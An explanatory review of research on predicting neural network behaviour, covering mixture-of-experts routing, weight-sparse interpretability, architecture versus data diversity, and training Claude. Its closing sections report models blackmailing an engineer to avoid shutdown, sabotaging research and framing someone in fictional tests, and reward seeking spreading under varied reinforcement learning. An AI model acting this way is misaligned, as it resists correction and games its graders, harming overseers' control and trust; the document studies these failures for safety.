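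Checking is harder when the system acts in the physical world, because the checker can't read the whole situation as it can a proof or a program. In a car, it has to rely on sensors and on a network that interprets them. Engineers call a checker that blocks or corrects unsafe actions a shield, and Marra and colleagues note that its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. A shield that stops a car for pedestrians would fail if the network labeled them as red lights. Another way to limit what a network does is to prove properties of its outputs, which engineers have attempted for aircraft collision avoidance.

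A car's designer also has to decide what the car does when the shield rejects every action the network proposes. A mathematician can retry a failed proof later, but a car on a motorway has to act immediately, and stopping in its lane may also be dangerous.

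## Sparse models: expert routing and mostly-zero weights

In a neurosymbolic system, people can read the rules but usually not the network that supplies the concepts. Sparse designs reduce the number of parts that can influence an output, which might make the network easier to follow. Engineers use "sparse" for two different designs, expert routing and mostly-zero weights.

A mixture of experts contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. Most of the model is idle for any one token, but nearly every weight inside an expert is nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore classify mixtures of experts as "weight-dense" in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Training a weight-sparse transformer, by contrast, sets nearly all the weights to exactly zero, which leaves very few connections. The remaining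 weights are available for every token.

### How a router chooses experts

The experts take the place of the single small network in an ordinary transformer layer. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard design. The router gives each expert i a score sᵢ, calculated from the token's internal state x. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

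y = total of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the k chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Its weight gᵢ is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the chosen experts, so the weights add up to 1. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, each layer has 128 experts and runs 8 of them for each token. The model uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token.

Teng, Li and Wen (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* that the choice of the top k experts is discontinuous at a tie. Suppose a layer has three experts and runs the two with the highest scores. The scores are 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00, and the experts' outputs are 1, 5 and −5. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 5, or about 2.1. If a tiny change in the text swaps the last two scores, the third expert runs instead of the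 second, and the output drops to about −0.6. If the layer ran all three experts and weighted them by their scores, the same change would move the output only from 0.59 to 0.56.

Such swaps are common even when the text and the weights stay the same. In reinforcement learning, engineers often generate text with one program and train with another, and tiny numerical differences can change the routing. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that about 10% of routers chose different experts in the two programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a 24-layer model, only 8.0% of tokens went to the same experts in every layer under both programs.

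The effect on the output was usually moderate. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the differences between the two programs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.240 when all the routes matched and 0.457 when the routes differed in at least seven layers. A difference of 0.457 changes a token's odds by a factor of about 1.6, which could change which of two closely scored tokens ranks first but would rarely displace a token with a large lead.

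### Do experts have specialties that people can name?

If one expert handled medicine and another handled Spanish, an engineer could check which experts an unfamiliar input activates and guess how the model will treat it. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) found similar specialization in a small image classifier with eight experts and ten image classes, where most experts were strongly associated with one or two classes. But text has far more topics than a layer has experts, so each expert in a language model has to handle many topics, which may be unrelated.

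Earlier studies of language models had mixed results, which Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) review in *RouterInterp*. The developers of Mixtral, a mixture of experts, found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts it activated. Two other groups looked at which tokens each expert received and found that specialization varied widely. Some researchers found experts that favored business text or a particular language, and others removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show only that an expert takes part in a task, though it may do many other things as well.

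They tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, described each feature in words, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single specialty would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 groups. The experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 11.3 groups, and those in OLMoE, a smaller model, averaged 10.8. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

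Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for these odd combinations. First, programming directives and spices rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Second, training usually penalizes the router for using some experts much more than others, so when a batch of training text is mostly about one topic, the router has to spread that topic over many experts.

An expert without a single specialty may still be predictable. Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe when the router chooses each expert, listing unrelated cases separately. A second language model used the description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. These predictions had an average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Always answering yes would have scored 0.26, and a method based on lists of frequent tokens scored 0.30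 and 0.34, respectively. The predictions concern only which expert will run, not what the model will write, and the new passages came from the same collection of text as those used to write the descriptions.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that experts come close to having a single meaning when the router activates a very small fraction of them, and it labels hundreds of experts automatically. When Lasy and colleagues tried this labeling method, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The original paper reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of the passages in its test activated the expert, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67. Both accounts may be partly right, because the units inside an expert could each have a clear meaning even if the router sends that expert text on unrelated topics.

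### Routing on difficult and unfamiliar inputs

Yoon and colleagues found that routers make their worst choices of experts where the choice matters most. They used correct solutions to hard mathematics problems written by Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each token, they compared the last-layer router's choice with 32 other sets of eight experts. They scored each set by the probability the model gave the solution's next token when using that set.

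They called a token "confident" if the 32 alternatives gave it an average probability above 90%, and "fragile" if the average was 50% or less. The router's choice was the best of the 33 for 51.9% of the confident tokens but only 0.8% of the fragile ones, compared with about 3% for a random pick. Fragile tokens got an average probability of 40.2% with the router's choice and 60.6% with the best alternative. Picking the best of 33 options in hindsight exaggerates what a better router could achieve. But the same pattern appeared in three other models, and retraining only the last layer's router changed results on competition mathematics.

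The likely cause is that training measures the error only for the experts that ran, so the training signal doesn't show whether another set would have done better on that token. A penalty for uneven use doesn't help much, because it depends on how often the router uses each expert overall, not on which expert suits a particular token.

These were familiar kinds of problem, and there is less evidence about unfamiliar ones. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) describe routers as brittle when the inputs change, because developers normally freeze them after training. They got better results by adding a memory of similar past cases to the router. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) reports that a router's scores become flatter on harder or more ambiguous inputs, which should make near-ties like the one between 2.01 and 2.00 more common. The paper's methods for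 detecting unfamiliar inputs scored only 0.64 to 0.67 on the scale that Li and colleagues used for their bracket forecasts, where guessing scores 0.5. Such signs of uncertainty may therefore not give engineers a reliable warning that an input is unfamiliar.

Teng and colleagues measured how much bad routing can harm a model by forcing one with 746 million weights to use experts from the middle of each token's ranking instead of the top. They trained a second version with a method that puts more emphasis on the experts with the highest losses, so that a poor choice of expert would do less harm.

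| Training method | Loss with normal routing | Loss with forced misrouting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3.187 | 7.249 |
| Extra weight on high-loss experts | 3.182 | 7.071 |

A loss of 3.187 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 24, and a loss of 7.249 to about 1 in 1,400. The new training reduced the added loss by only 4.3%, so choosing the wrong experts still made the predictions much worse. Real routing errors are probably milder than this, since a router that confuses two nearly tied experts still picks one it ranked highly.

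The same researchers ran both versions on 60,000 out-of-distribution examples from six families of benchmarks. The average loss was nearly the same (3.151 with standard training and 3.157 with the new method), but the gap between the best and worst experts was 7.0% smaller with the new method. The experiment tested whether the experts performed about equally well on unfamiliar text. The researchers did not predict what either version would do with a particular example.

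Developers adopted mixtures of experts for efficiency, because a model can have many more weights with little extra computation per token. None of these studies found that people can forecast a mixture's behavior on unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary transformer's, and none compared retrained copies on such inputs. Proving a bound could even be harder for a mixture, because an engineer would have to cover every set of experts that the stated inputs might activate, and there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128 in a single layer.

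### Training a transformer with mostly zero weights

Weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, were designed to be understandable to people. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept half the weights in a table containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7, then 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

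Since each unit has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread one concept over many units. To test whether this made the models simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks that each involve choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task, they pruned the model, searching for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with all other parts frozen at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense transformer (one with mostly nonzero weights) that had the same pretraining loss. When they disabled a circuit and left everything else intact, the model did much worse at the task, so it depended on those parts.

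One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. A node is an individual unit or a point where a layer reads or writes a number. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

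A zero weight also gives a very limited guarantee that the two parts it would have joined can't affect each other directly on any input. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this certainty the method's big advantage. But the two parts can still affect each other indirectly, through other parts, so the zeros don't by themselves put any useful limit on the model's answers.

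### The cost in capability and computing

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but worsened the pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. However, they have not managed to keep the circuits easy to understand beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, so matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. This is partly because AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on scattered numbers. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most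 capable dense ones.

So they tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", small learned functions that translate between the two models' internal states at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

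### A bracket counter and the failures it predicted

Li and colleagues forecast their bracket models' behavior from attention patterns that often weren't part of the mechanism. Gao and colleagues had a description of the mechanism itself and used it to predict two failures. In this task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat, or with two if it is inside another list. The circuit has seven nodes and four connections and works in three steps:

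- A detector becomes active at each opening bracket.
- An attention head averages the detector's signal over all the text so far.
- A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above it.

An average is an unreliable substitute for a count because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.15, and with one otherwise. In a text of 10 tokens, a flat list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows until the text has 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05, and the model should close the list with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, since a text of 10 tokens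 would then have an average of 0.2.

Both predictions were right. The model failed to close long nested lists properly, and a comment with stray opening brackets made it write two closing brackets after a flat list. The researchers confirmed the failure on long lists in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit.

This is a real forecast about unusual inputs, based on knowing how the model works, but it is only one example. Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They also didn't make many forecasts and report how many were wrong.

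The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The sparse model was easier to interpret, but it behaved no better on these inputs. Being easier to interpret could still help, because someone who found the weakness in a small sparse model would know to look for it in a dense one. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different seeds.

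A forecaster also has to know which circuit to look for. The nodes in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, nearly all of which play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the circuit without examples of the task. This is a serious limitation for unfamiliar inputs, since some of the other connections could become important in situations nobody examined.

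### Circuits that mispredict the model

A forecast based on a small circuit can be wrong, as Drori (2026) found in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever matched the first person named.

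The sentences used to find the circuit always contained one male and one female name. Two rules fit these sentences equally well: matching the first name's gender, or choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different pronouns for a sentence like "when rita was at the house, mia hugged her", in which both names are female. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule.

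Drori ran the pruning program 100 times on the same model, changing only the random seed, and kept the 77 circuits that did the original task well. Many of them followed the wrong rule, so anyone relying on one would have wrongly predicted that the model fails on same-gender sentences. This is underspecification again, this time among explanations of one trained model, which fit the same data but disagree on new inputs.

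Pruning could even produce a circuit for a nonsensical task. In Drori's test, the correct answer was "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy, while the normal pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. In other cases, a node meant one thing in the circuit and another in the full model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of studying models this way.

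Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also set the unused parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. Their forecast about long lists doesn't depend on those tests, because they checked it on the full model.

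### What single weights do

Another approach examines one weight at a time instead of pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) set single weights to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

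To test a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally, 2.010 with the weight off everywhere, and 2.002 with it on only where the rule applies. The rule then accounts for 80% of the weight's effect, because keeping the weight on there removes 0.008 of the 0.010 increase in loss. They also ran the reverse test, with the weight on only where the rule did *not* apply. A rule passed if the weight kept at least 75% of its effect in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and if the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

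| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models is large, and the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers used other language models to write the rules. But even in the best sparse model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules predict when a weight will matter, but not how it will affect the output. The new samples came from the same kind of text as the old ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran Gao and colleagues' model on English stories and French Wikipedia, where its loss was much higher than on Python code, but didn't test whether the rules still held there.

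### Better forecasts or easier explanations?

The evidence that weight sparsity makes models easier to explain is much stronger than the evidence that it makes their behavior easier to forecast. Researchers have found smaller circuits in two sets of models, and single weights are easier to describe in both. The evidence for better forecasts comes mainly from the bracket counter. To test forecasting properly, researchers would give one group of people a sparse model's circuit and another group the best available analysis of a dense model with the same loss, ask both groups to predict their model's answers on unfamiliar inputs, and score the predictions. Li and colleagues scored forecasts for their bracket models in a similar way, but none of these studies of weight-sparse models did.

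It is also unknown whether retrained sparse models would behave alike. Drori's 77 circuits came from one trained model, so their disagreement isn't evidence either way. If retrained copies used different circuits, engineers would have to repeat the analysis for each one.

The behaviors that most worry safety researchers are also far more complex than closing a bracket. Commenting on Leo Gao's 2025 forum post about the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the high-level goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important area, such as deception or goal-seeking, instead of trying to explain a whole large model. They have not yet tried this, and they accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

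## Task-specific architectures against diverse training data

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models were easier to explain than dense ones but behaved no better on long lists. To change what a network does on unfamiliar inputs, a designer can fit the architecture to the task or vary the training data. Two studies from 2026 support opposite choices. One greatly improved small transformers by changing a few fixed functions inside them. The other removed several distinctive features of transformers and found that those features weren't needed when the training data were varied enough.

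### Fitting a transformer's functions to a task

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplication and addition. Designers add a few non-linear functions because the network would be little more than a linear model without them. The small network in each layer often uses GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU, and attention uses softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Designers normally use the same functions for every task.

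In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced these functions with adjustable curves. Training sets each curve's height at evenly spaced points, and straight lines join the points. If the height is 0 at one point and 0.6 at the next, it is 0.3 halfway between them.

The shape of a network's activation function affects which rules the network can learn easily. Suppose the task is to decide whether a count is odd. A zigzag function that is 0 at every even number and 1 at every odd number gives the answer in one step. A ReLU bends only once, so a single layer would need roughly one ReLU unit for every number it has to handle. But the zigzag is poorly suited to deciding whether the count is above 10, which a ReLU network can do easily.

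In the first stage of the experiment, the researchers trained the weights on most of a task's data and adjusted the curves on a held-out part, such as 20%. If they had used the same examples for both, the curves might have suited only one set of weights. To make this less likely, they also trained eight models in parallel from different seeds, all sharing the same curves. In the second stage, they froze the curves, discarded the weights and trained new models from scratch in the usual way, with six seeds for each result.

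They did this for eight small tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers and finding an item in a list. The fitted designs learned addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times as fast as standard transformers. On some tasks, standard transformers varied greatly between seeds in both accuracy and learning speed, and the fitted designs eliminated this variation. The fitted designs also did better on new examples in tasks where the standard transformer matched its training data perfectly but still made mistakes on new examples.

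This is encouraging evidence of agreement across training runs, because copies that all score close to 100% must give nearly the same answers. However, most test examples were of the same kind as the training examples. The bracket task was an exception, where training examples had up to 20 symbols and test examples had 21 to 40.

Another exception was copying a sequence of symbols. A standard transformer trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols failed completely on longer ones. Alibi, an existing method that reduces attention to distant positions, helped somewhat. Teney and colleagues then fitted the curves of an Alibi model on sequences of up to 15 symbols, while still training the weights only on sequences of up to 10. The resulting model was more accurate on longer sequences, including some of 16 to 20 symbols, but didn't fully solve the problem. Fitting the curves also required examples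 beyond the original training range, and an engineer who has such examples could add them to the training data instead.

### The cost in generality

The researchers then trained models on each task with the curves fitted to every other task, which directly measures how much generality a specialized design gives up. Few of the benefits carried over, and those mostly between closely related tasks, such as adding numbers written forwards and backwards. Many of the designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they weren't fitted to.

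Teney and colleagues compared the designs after a fixed number of training steps, because several would eventually reach perfect accuracy. Some of the measured losses in accuracy may therefore reflect slower learning rather than a lower final score. One set of curves might also suit several tasks. The researchers fitted each design to a single narrow task and left open whether fitting it to many at once would avoid the losses.

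The choice of design mattered less for ordinary text. On a collection of simple children's stories, the best fitted designs changed next-token accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Designs fitted to one collection of text or computer code worked about as well on the others. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good design for language but far from one for arithmetic, and a designer who wants one model to handle both can't just use the curves that work best for arithmetic.

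### Varying the data instead

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied a task with two rules. Each prompt begins with an example in which the third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Two new tokens follow, and the model has to continue the pattern:

- ABA: after "cat dog cat, sun hat", the answer is "sun".
- ABB: after "cat dog dog, sun hat", the answer is "hat".

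The tokens in the experiment were arbitrary symbols. A model that has learned the rules should apply them to any tokens. A transformer trained from scratch had attention heads that compared the third token with the two before it. The heads' outputs depended on the rule and hardly at all on the particular tokens, so these outputs worked somewhat like the symbols A and B.

To test whether a model relied on such a representation, Li and Webb swapped the role of the third token inside the network. They averaged the internal state at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts, and separately over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. They then took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its internal state and added the ABB average, in every layer. If the model relies on an abstract role, it should now answer "hat" instead of "sun" to the first prompt above. The flip rate is the share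 of prompts for which the altered model gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires.

The flip rate rose with every kind of variety in the training data.

| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of training examples | Near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | Close to 100% (500 or more) |
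| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | Near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) |

The models trained on 200 examples also failed on ordinary new prompts, so their low flip rate isn't surprising. The results for tokens with fixed roles are more informative, because all of those models did almost perfectly on familiar prompts. Suppose "cat" is always an A in training and "dog" is always a B. A model can then identify the rule from the third token alone. But if a test prompt begins "dog cat dog", a model using this shortcut will wrongly identify the rule as ABB.

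When every token had a fixed role in training and the vocabulary had only 100 tokens, models failed on prompts that reversed the roles. Models with a much larger vocabulary got such prompts right, even though memorizing each token's role would still have fitted all their training data. The larger vocabulary probably made memorizing the roles harder than learning to compare tokens, creating a soft preference for comparison of the kind that Wilson recommends.

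### Removing the transformer's special features

Li and Webb then altered the transformer in three ways. One version had separate weights for each position in the text. Another used the same weights for looking for information, marking where it is and passing it on, which attention normally does with separate weights. A third compared tokens with a small learned network instead of the usual multiplication. The flip rate was 100% for the first two and about 90% for the third, which varied more between runs. A plain multilayer network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs but took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

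A second task had similar results. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model had to answer "tall", which required linking each name with the word after it. Both the transformer and the plain network had a flip rate of 100%. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of symbol-like mechanisms.

Their comparison of the altered transformers used a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, with which the standard transformer already had a flip rate of 100%, so it would not detect a benefit that appears only when data are scarce. Another of their experiments suggests that design can matter when data are scarce. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the standard 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when it first learned the task, while a two-layer model had a rate of 96.2%, so an engineer who stopped training at that point would have got a different kind of model from each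 design. The larger model did develop the mechanism, but only after about 6.5 times as much training as it needed to do well on familiar prompts.

The two studies also tested different kinds of unfamiliar input. All of the ABA and ABB prompts had five tokens, so the unfamiliar ones differed only in which tokens they contained, and training on a large vocabulary could prepare a model for that. Teney and colleagues' copying models had to handle sequences with more symbols than their weights were trained on. A plain network with a fixed number of input positions can't accept longer prompts, however varied its training data. Even if a network can do without a feature, a better version of that feature may still help, as the fitted curves did.

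### Learned biases and distant tasks

A designer can also put a bias into a network's starting weights. In meta-learning, the training program adjusts these weights over many related tasks so that the network can learn the next task from a few examples. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained 430 models this way to test whether good starting weights could make up for differences between architectures. They used plain multilayer networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

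In one task, the networks received five labeled objects and had to infer the rule behind the labels, such as "red and large". With random starting weights and 200 training steps, accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 73.4% across architectures and input formats (pictures or strings of bits). With learned starting weights and one training step, it ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%, so the gap between the best and worst results shrank from about 10 points to 3.5.

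The networks did far worse on tasks outside their training range. In another experiment, they received noisy examples of the remainder after dividing by a hidden number and had to predict the remainder for other inputs. They were trained on divisors from 1 to 20 and tested on divisors from 21 to 40. The mean squared error was at most 0.3 on familiar divisors, but between 52 and 113 on the new ones for every architecture. Always answering with the average remainder would have given an error of about 80.

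Practice even made the networks less accurate in this test. When they received an example for every whole number from 0 to 99, every architecture had a larger error starting from learned weights than starting from random weights and training for ten steps. An LSTM, for instance, kept fitting patterns like those of the smaller divisors, despite clear evidence against them. Someone who knew what the network had practiced could have predicted roughly this kind of mistake. But designers can read a built-in rule, such as taking the minimum, whereas they have to test a network to discover the assumptions in its learned starting weights.

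Architecture mattered more when the practice tasks were a narrow sample of the test tasks. The networks had to learn to recognize 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each. The table shows their accuracy on alphabets they had never seen.

| Network | Random start | Practice on all 30 training alphabets | Practice on 12 ancient alphabets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain multilayer | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
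| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

The transformer nearly matched the convolutional network when trained on varied alphabets, but fell 34 points behind when trained only on ancient ones. The convolutional network's shared weights are useful for any alphabet, while the transformer had to train on many alphabets to learn much of what it needed.

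### The bitter lesson and its limits

The general argument for relying on data is Sutton's "bitter lesson", which Ebtekar and colleagues cite. Sutton based it on fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition, where built-in human understanding often helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. On this view, a network whose functions are chosen to fit arithmetic has a temporary advantage, and a larger standard model will probably overtake it.

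Teney and colleagues agree with earlier work that found architecture can matter less as models grow. Their own models were tiny, mostly with two to four layers, and they accept that the differences may vanish with more data. But they argue that today's models may need to be so large partly because their biases are unsuited to what they have to learn. The objection about size also applies to Li and Webb, whose transformer had about 90 million weights but handled tasks far simpler than almost anything people ask of a language model.

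Sutton's argument is about which methods become most capable, but a more capable model isn't necessarily more predictable. For example, when D'Amour and colleagues retrained their larger, more accurate image network, the copies still disagreed with each other. The best evidence on whether training data can make a large model predictable comes from attempts to train language models to behave well in unfamiliar situations.

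### What the content of training data changes in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this through training data. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers measured how often a model chose the harmful option in three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

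The researchers first wrote dilemmas similar to the tests and trained the model on examples in which the assistant made the right choice. This helped only a little. The examples helped much more when the assistant also reasoned about its values in them. The most efficient data instead showed the assistant giving careful advice to a user who faced a dilemma.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
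| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional data | None | 22% |
| Right choices in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data also led to the best overall result in a broader automated audit of the model's behavior, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in that audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training, so the blackmail test alone was a very poor guide to the rest of its behavior.

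These results show that the content of training data can strongly affect how a large model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. They are weaker evidence that diversity itself helps, because the best and worst datasets also differed in quality. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the final rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, even though the dilemmas were equally varied.

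In a cleaner test of diversity, the researchers kept the users' requests the same but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. The model improved somewhat faster on the misbehavior tests during reinforcement learning. None of the experiments compared architectures, so they don't show that data matter more than design.

Kutasov and colleagues also don't show that people can forecast what a given dataset will do. They call several of their results surprising, and write that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict the effects of these methods in new settings. An engineer could reuse a dataset that worked before, but would still have to test the new model.

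A model's earlier training also matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values, so a forecaster who had only the fine-tuning data could not have told them apart.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This account fits the results of training on test-like dilemmas better than the results of training on the advice data. By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to develop training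 fixes for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which training will carry over well.

Models retrained on identical data may still behave differently. In Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), a small language model was trained with reinforcement learning in 60 separate runs. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The question asking for the reward had two versions, and runs with the same version used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one identified itself as the "Guardian Angel of China", and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a reward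 with no criteria constrains behavior far less than ordinary training does. But the result shows that the prompts determine little about a model's behavior when the reward doesn't favor any particular behavior.

### Varied training and reward seeking

More varied reinforcement learning could also make an unwanted strategy more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during this training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which a model does whatever earns a high score instead of the task its developers intended.

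Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which strengthens whatever strategies earned a reward. If all the updates come from one programming exercise, a trick that works only in that exercise can be strengthened 1,000 times, and so can a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the updates come equally from 100 exercises, each specific trick is strengthened only about 10 times, but the general habit can still be strengthened 1,000 times.

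Sincerely trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it would gain from variety in the same way if graders always rewarded it. As in CoinRun, the reward doesn't distinguish this strategy from reward seeking when both lead to the same actions, but reward seeking gets more reward when a grader makes a mistake. Variety in Li and Webb's data pushed models toward a general rule that was right for their task, but in reinforcement learning with imperfect graders, the general rule that variety favors may be the wrong one.

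A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied the training has to be for that reasoning to dominate afterwards. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so a forecaster could in principle extend it to untested cases. Another toy model, in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, suggests that early luck can matter too, because the strategies a model happens to try first get reinforced and then crowd out the others.

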